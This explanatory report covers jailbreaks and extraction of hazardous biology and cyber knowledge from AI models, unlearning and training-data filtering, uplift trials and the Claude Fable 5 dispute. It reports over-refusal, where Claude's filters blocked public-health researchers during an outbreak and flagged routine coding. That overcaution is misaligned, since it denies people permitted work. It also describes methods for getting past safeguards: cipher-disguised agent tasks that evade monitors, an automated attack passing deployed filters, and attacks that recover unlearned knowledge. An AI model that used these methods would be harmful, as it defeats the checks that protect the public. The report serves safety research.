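Jailbreaks lowered scores much more when the model had to carry out a task. In a preliminary test, an agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training did 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and handing parts of the work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks cut its average score by 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the question-and-answer tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small reasoning errors build up from step to step, though they didn't test this.

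The 40% could be too high or too low. The attackers had to disguise the whole job, because a monitor would stop an agent that worked in plain text. With every cipher, the agents reverted to plain language in a quarter to three quarters of their turns, so a real monitor would have caught many of them. But the team adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents might lose less.

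### Getting past the filters as well

Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current filters, so the accuracy they lose matters less in practice. However, one automated attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the deployed filters on three Claude models, and it lowered accuracy on the five science tests by less than 5%. For the 25 prompts, Zhu and colleagues recorded only whether the filter blocked the exchange, so the result doesn't show that the replies were correct.

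An earlier Anthropic measurement looks much more reassuring. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, both of which broke up the request and disguised the reply. Without them, the model got 74.2% of the GPQA Diamond questions right. Under one attack it got 49%, and under the other 32.3%. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the second attack had destroyed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing:

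(74.2 − 32.3) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 0.85

The gap between 32.3% and 49% comes from the type of attack, since the model and questions were the same. Most of the difference from the later study comes from the strength of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together with Opus 4, averaged 51.4% on the same test under the 28 jailbreaks, so 49% was fairly typical for models of that generation. Opus 4.5 averaged 68.5%, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 87.3%.

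The studies also differ in method. Zhu and colleagues tried ten wordings of each question and kept the best result, while the earlier test had the model reason before answering. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that did less damage.

Developers sometimes write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not count on jailbreaks making the answers worse. That seems right for questions a model can answer in one reply. For long tasks, the 40% loss offers some protection, but it comes from a preliminary test of 30 tasks, which is too little evidence to rely on.

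### Training a model to forget

A jailbreak can't extract knowledge a model doesn't have. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, points out that a model with no knowledge of bomb-making is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning, or keep it out of the training data.

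*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) tested five unlearning methods on two small open models. The researchers asked the models WMDP questions before and after unlearning, then attacked the models to see whether the knowledge came back. They also wrote 100 safe questions on closely related biology to check whether a method removed more than it should. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

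| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, asked plainly | WMDP biology, strongest attack | Related safe biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | – | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 |

SimNPO seemed to have removed almost all the knowledge when the model was tested with plain questions. Under attack, the model recovered to within nine points of its original score, so SimNPO had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. RMU resisted the attack, but it also reduced the model to guessing on safe biology and cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 60% to 40%. On the other model, Zephyr-7B, RMU did little harm to general knowledge, but the score on related safe biology still fell from 98% to 47%.

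The figures for safe biology need some caution because a language model wrote the questions and no biologist checked them. Llama-3-8B also answered all 100 correctly before unlearning, but only 69% of the WMDP questions, so the safe biology questions may be easier than intended, or their wording may give away the answers.

The strongest attack on Llama-3-8B needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Two attacks that work through conversation alone recovered nothing useful from that model, so unlearning would protect a commercial chatbot better than the table suggests. However, on a Zephyr-7B model treated with one unlearning method, a conversational attack raised the score from 26.6% to 54.1%, so a developer would have to check the particular combination of method and model.

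### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. Their stricter filter removed the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on unrelated subjects.

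The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. But if a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool could find such passages, though anyone with the tool could read them directly.

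Filtering had a smaller effect in an Anthropic experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the test had little room to show a larger effect.

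Filtering training data appears to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. They also had the models answer common health questions in their own words, which is closer to what an attacker wants than multiple-choice answers. Another model judged the token-filtered model's answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

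The protection is weaker for models that anyone can download, because their users can train them further. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and filtering hurt the larger ones' performance on viral proteins more. But further training on the missing proteins restored that performance, at a cost of about $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

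Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, so good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can use the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain on the subject.

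Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot can't do any of this further training, so filtering could firmly limit what they can extract from a commercial model. Outsiders can't tell how much companies have used filtering. OpenAI says in its documentation for the open-weight model it released in 2025 that it filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. According to Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, said that the big companies could do such filtering but "are incredibly secretive" about their training. EleutherAI says that no company has published how much data it removed or what effect this had.

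Opus 4.6 answered 89.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so it still has most of the background knowledge that WMDP covers, whatever Anthropic removed from its training data. But the questions are harmless, so a model could do well on them and still lack the most dangerous details.

### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they also tested on 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. Like the tests of split questions, multiple-choice tests also provide a list of options that a real attacker wouldn't have.

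Zhu and colleagues also had an advantage that a real attacker would lack, because they used the correct answers to pick the best of ten wordings for each jailbreak. An attacker couldn't simply adopt a standard wording, since none was best in more than about a fifth of cases. But a skilled attacker would probably try the wordings on harmless questions first and hope that the best one carried over.

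Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the losses carry over from harmless questions to harmful ones. They tested only Claude models, though they expect the trend to hold for others.

No one has published expert grades for the correctness of a complete set of answers extracted from a commercial model. FAR.AI came closest to extracting a large set, with up to 72 answers per attack in each subject, but it didn't check their accuracy.

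Researchers could do such a study without publishing anything dangerous. Specialists would grade answers to the same forbidden questions from a jailbroken model and an unguarded one, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and only the scores would be released. The study would need a developer's cooperation, and Nikolić and colleagues have asked developers to give researchers access to models without safeguards for this kind of work. The specialists' time would be expensive, because they would have to check every step of every answer, even those that look right.

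## What extraction means for biological and other misuse risk

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. According to the Journal's sources, as reported by Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and found some of the answers "deadly accurate". The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow some of the instructions.

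OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. It banned the users but didn't notify the authorities, which US law doesn't require. The company says it refers cases to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible. It also says its biology safeguards include monitors that look for suspicious activity in every product running its leading models, block unsafe replies and start an automated review, with human reviewers where needed. At least some of the banned users evidently received answers anyway.

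These reports are good evidence that leaks happen, but they don't show how complete any leak was. It's unclear how many of the users needed a jailbreak, or how many of each user's questions ChatGPT answered or refused. Pearl notes that the Journal doesn't fully explain how the queries came to light, though it strongly implies that they weren't tests. The count of "hundreds" can only include people somebody noticed.

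Anthropic's published cases involve more skilled people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August the company disrupted five possible attempts to use Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances viruses to study them. Anthropic doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude, but it is concerned that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls". Tests for universal jailbreaks assume a novice, so they are a poor guide to how well safeguards stop skilled researchers.

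### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A reported jailbreak led the US government to force Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model from Anthropic, off the market days after its release on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report of its researchers getting past some of the model's safeguards. On Friday the government imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

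People who knew what the researchers had extracted disagreed about whether it mattered. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown the report by Anthropic, describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that a developer can't block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

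Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, described the findings as a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But in Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

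The government's side is less well documented. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access. An official said the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. That suggests the officials cared mostly about what the safeguards still blocked. On this view, a jailbreak that has extracted only harmless material is still alarming because it may later extract something dangerous.

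This is a reasonable worry, but it depends on whether the technique works on other requests. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public never saw a test of Amazon's technique on a list of prohibited tasks. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins in a PBS interview that little had come out about what had so alarmed officials.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also raises more false alarms during routine coding, so programmers lost some help with ordinary work. Haiku 4.5 would give attackers the help that the filter blocks.

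The draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July includes this comparison. A jailbreak scores on capability gain only if it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and if it scores zero there, the scoring ends, however broad the jailbreak is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today. Amazon's finding would probably rate at or near the bottom of this scale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that outcome, but a scale that ignored what other tools can do would be worse.

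### Why the last few answers could matter

A leak of one answer and a leak of nearly all of them may differ in danger by far more than the counts suggest. Sharma and colleagues' chain-of-steps model shows why. If a project needs 20 withheld answers and a jailbreak gets each one with probability c, the chance of getting all of them is c²⁰:

0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% therefore makes a complete set almost seven times as likely. An attack that only just meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak would get all 20 answers about 0.3% of the time, and an attack needs about 97% coverage to have an even chance of getting them all. If this calculation captured everything that matters, a developer could greatly reduce misuse risk by reliably withholding one answer in ten.

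However, the steps aren't independent. If the card-trick chatbot has ten routines with 20 secrets each and reveals 180 of the 200 secrets, coverage is 90% however the 20 refusals are distributed. But if they are spread evenly, two to a routine, nobody can perform any of the routines, whereas if they all concern one routine with a hidden assistant, the other nine are completely exposed. Real refusals cluster, as BioTIER's one widely answered theme showed.

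The formula also treats every answer as correct. If a tenth of the answers are wrong and the attacker can't tell which, 99% coverage gives 20 correct answers only about 10% of the time. However, an attacker can try several jailbreaks, so the relevant coverage is that of all of them combined.

The largest omission is that people can fill gaps from books, websites, colleagues or other models. If someone can get a share r of the answers without the jailbreak, their chance of having the answer at each step rises from c to c + (1 − c) × r. The table shows the chance of having all 20 answers.

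| Answers available elsewhere | No jailbreak | 75% coverage | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3% | 12% | 82% |
| Half | under 0.001% | 7% | 36% | 90% |
| 90% | 12% | 60% | 82% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | 95% | 98% | 99.8% |

An attack with 75% coverage is nearly useless to a person with no other source, but it raises the chance of success from 12% to 60% for someone who could already find 90% of the answers. No jailbreak adds much for someone who could find 99%. The most worrying user of a partial jailbreak is therefore a fairly well-informed person with a few gaps. These figures probably overstate the help, because developers try to withhold what is hard to find elsewhere, so the answers a jailbreak misses would tend to be missing from other sources too.

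The steps also differ in difficulty. Library books might explain 19 of the 20 moves in a card routine but not the twentieth. A jailbreak that extracted only the twentieth would have 5% coverage but supply everything the reader lacked, while one that extracted the other 19 would add nothing despite its 95% coverage. A better score would weight each question by how much the chance of success falls without its answer. SecureBio does this coarsely by separating the information most useful for a catastrophe from other sensitive research. Finer weights would require experts to agree on where the bottlenecks are, and the weighted list would show would-be attackers exactly what they are missing.

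### What novices managed with a model's help

Uplift trials test more directly whether extracted answers matter. They measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was the largest public randomised trial in laboratory biology at the time it appeared, in February 2026.

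The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to work with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and attempt five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people judging whether they succeeded didn't know who had used a model.

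The models ran without the companies' safety filters. Their training could still have led them to refuse some requests, but participants were much closer to complete extraction than anyone jailbreaking a filtered chatbot would be. Even so, only 4 of the 77 participants with access to the models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

With so few successes, the trial couldn't detect a moderate effect. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Other results lean towards a small benefit:

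| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant, and it excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The people with language models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

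The chat logs help explain the small effect. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with models first requested materials sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as people without models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand movements that text can't. Over the eight weeks, people using models came to think the models helped less, while people without them came to think models would have helped more.

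The same kind of help looks much more powerful on written and coding problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on such problems in biology. Accuracy rose a little over threefold, from about 5% to over 17%; the study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial recalls in a post for METR (2026) that, before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. High scores on such questions evidently carried over only weakly to beginners' work in the laboratory.

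Results from earlier trials also varied widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants that found at most mild uplift and an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people that found none. It also lists a trial that found 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold from Claude Sonnet 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such results directly, because some studies score written plans and others score physical work. It recommends separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from mistakes.

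Nobody can run a study in which someone builds a bioweapon, as Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand points out in a Financial Times report that appeared in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Hong and colleagues' trial used tasks with harmless materials as a substitute. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, which made the work easier for novices than it would be in real life. But the novices had no experienced colleague to ask and couldn't use the laboratory outside the sessions, while an attacker might have both help and more time.

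The models are also from mid-2025, and leading models have improved a lot since. Jailbreaks now barely reduce the strongest models' accuracy on written questions, so an attacker might get better instructions today than these participants got with the filters off. The trial is evidence that text alone didn't make most beginners competent, but it is much weaker evidence that text alone never will.

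### Whether information is the bottleneck

People who build the models are among those who see a near-term danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Financial Times that a large-scale bioweapon incident was possible within a year. Bettelheim and Owens describe a September survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They worried most that it would help less skilled people and states.

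The 2023 demonstration that did most to spread this concern came from the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who asked ChatGPT for help with a pathogen that could cause mass death. The Star reports that it gave accurate instructions and listed materials to buy. Esvelt packed the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. This shows that a chatbot could help a trained biologist plan the work and buy the materials. The demonstration stopped just before the lab work, where nearly all of Hong and colleagues' participants failed.

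The opposing view is that a lack of hands-on skill, materials or time limits attackers more than a lack of information does. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the premise that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Pearl makes the same point about less technical help. Boko Haram fighters reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and Pearl thinks a reputable book would probably have helped them just as much.

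The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. A lone novice lacks nearly everything, so more text won't get them far. A trained scientist already has the skill and may need only a few answers, and specialists quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* thought chatbots could be especially dangerous when used by such people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states may gain relatively little because they're already capable, but that a small gain could matter more when combined with specialists and good laboratories. It adds that organised groups can pool skills and insiders can bypass the checks.

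The argument that novices lack hands-on skill also weakens as software does more of the work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly run biological design tools by themselves, which lets more people use the tools and experts test far more designs. An attacker who extracts completed work from an agent needs less skill than one who extracts instructions. Someone still has to do the bench work, though GovAI expects that some of it may be automated too.

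David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists haven't reached a consensus on the level of risk. That seems fair. The trial evidence supports the sceptics on novices working alone, but it provides little information about experts.

### How developers and governments use the results

Developers first assess what a model could do without safeguards. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent the High rating, which activates extra safeguards, because it might help novices create biological threats. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating at launch, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating in the autumn of 2025. Whether a model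 meets the threshold is thus a judgment made under uncertainty, and a company can revise it in either direction.

A safety case for a model above the threshold has to argue that the safeguards withhold enough of what the model knows. The main evidence is coverage results: when bounty testers fail to get all the listed questions answered, a developer infers that a novice couldn't complete a whole weapons project. This inference relies on something like the 20-step model, including its assumption that the attacker has no other way to fill the gaps. It also depends on Anthropic's view that a novice needs reliable, detailed answers to the vast majority of questions. A safety case that also covered experts would need to show that an attacker can't extract the few most important answers, which the published bounties weren't designed to test.

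Developers have prepared responses for when someone finds a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's document on its ASL-3 safeguards lists bounties, contractors who watch forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks, and a set of rapid responses with different trade-offs. In June 2026 the company added a team to monitor reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to disrupt power grids, it promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also committed to notifying the government of significant jailbreaks.

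Timm and colleagues propose a lower bar, which FAR.AI calls its Minimal Standard. A model fails if known or easily found combinations of common jailbreaks reliably get it to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, since the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target. They think a full safety case requires both a model of the risk and strong testing. A developer whose model fails has little excuse, because competitors have already described and deployed defences that would have worked.

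Governments don't yet have a settled threshold for how much a jailbreak must extract before they act. In the Fable dispute they acted on a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". An official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes two bills that would put some rules into law. One would require leading developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. The other would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system it judged capable of catastrophic harm. Neither description includes a measure of how much a jailbreak extracts, so it's unclear how large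 a leak would fall under either bill.

### The weakest model an attacker can use

One company's safeguards can't keep information from an attacker who can get it elsewhere. Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users could "shop around", since the cost of breaking leading models differs more than a hundredfold. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot. An attacker who can't get 99% coverage from the best-guarded model might reach it by combining answers from a less guarded model with a few from the best-guarded one.

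Developers of less capable models use this to argue that a release adds little risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial by Reflection, the company that makes Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either a pre-release version of Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Those with Beam scored lower, and fewer of them earned any points. Reflection used the result as one input in judging Beam's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do. The trial was too small for the difference to reach statistical significance, and it compared only written plans.

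Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes, but it can mislead if everyone relies on it. Each developer can correctly say that its model is only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last one, even as the weakest publicly available model becomes more dangerous every year. The same drift appears in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, where the score for an identical output falls to zero as other tools catch up.

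For a leading model, then, strong safeguards mostly delay misuse. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in ability, which suggests how long the delay lasts. Pearl describes how developers can train cheap open models on the answers of leading ones, and users can then remove the refusals. Four months is enough to warn the makers of vulnerable software or tighten other controls, but the protection is temporary. According to CybersecAsia, some AI leaders have therefore asked the US Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. Screening can stop an attacker even if they already have all the information they need.

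### The cost of testing and of refusing

A good test of extraction produces information that would help attackers. A complete list of forbidden questions, with correct answers and a weight for the importance of each, would be close to a manual. Testers therefore publish less than they know. Timm and colleagues printed two shortened transcripts, showing the forbidden request and parts of the reply but not the jailbreak, and gave the full transcripts privately to the affected companies. SecureBio kept its theme anonymous and Anthropic chose safe bounty questions for the same reason.

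These precautions make results harder to check. An outsider can't judge whether FAR.AI's hidden answers were really dangerous, and a safe question may be a poor substitute for a dangerous one. In the Fable dispute, Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, so most people had to choose whom to believe. A workable compromise is to let a few independent specialists read everything and publish only their scores and disagreements. More review of this kind in June might have shortened the dispute.

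Refusals also cause immediate problems for people doing legitimate work. Digital Trends relays a report that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. A filter that can't tell a public health agency from an attacker is especially harmful during an outbreak. The same article says that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to have their models refuse many biology questions because health workers and drug researchers rely on the models. If the Journal's account is right, that reluctance is one reason users got answers about poisons.

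*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tries to measure both the effect of safeguards and the burden they place on legitimate users. Two of the six configurations in its second study passed a rule designed to limit that burden, so acceptable settings are possible but not automatic. The paper doesn't claim to measure biological risk, which would need evidence from people attempting real tasks.

Vetted access could reduce both problems. Esvelt argues that companies should restrict more biology and open it to approved users. Amodei has suggested that drug companies' existing rules for handling dangerous materials could serve as a basis. If the disease-control researchers had been approved before the outbreak, the filter would not have had to stop them. But Anthropic's own cases involved people who evade access controls, and an insider at an approved laboratory would have legitimate credentials,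 so safety would depend partly on the checks on institutions.

### Cyber and chemical misuse

Cyber risk differs from biological risk mainly because an attacker can test extracted help immediately, by running the code, and a failed attempt takes only minutes. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the Financial Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas finding one in biology takes slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Wrong answers and missing steps are therefore less of an obstacle to cyberattacks, and a single correct answer, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, can be enough for an attack. Anthropic's draft scale allows for this by letting reviewers raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if its output is severe enough by itself.

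Defenders also need the same help as attackers much more often in cybersecurity than in biology. Moussouris points out that bugs still exist when a model's safeguards make them harder to find. An extracted flaw can become harmless once somebody patches it, but there is no real equivalent to a patch for a pathogen.

Chemical weapons, like biological ones, require materials and physical work, but poisons don't spread from person to person. The experts in the September survey worried more about biology that could cause a pandemic than about chemical attacks. Chemical attacks can still kill many people. In 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people and injured thousands with sarin on Tokyo's trains. Most of the queries that OpenAI described to the Journal were about poisons, and in FAR.AI's test, chemistry was the easiest domain to break on both of the weaker models, measured by the cost of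 a random search.
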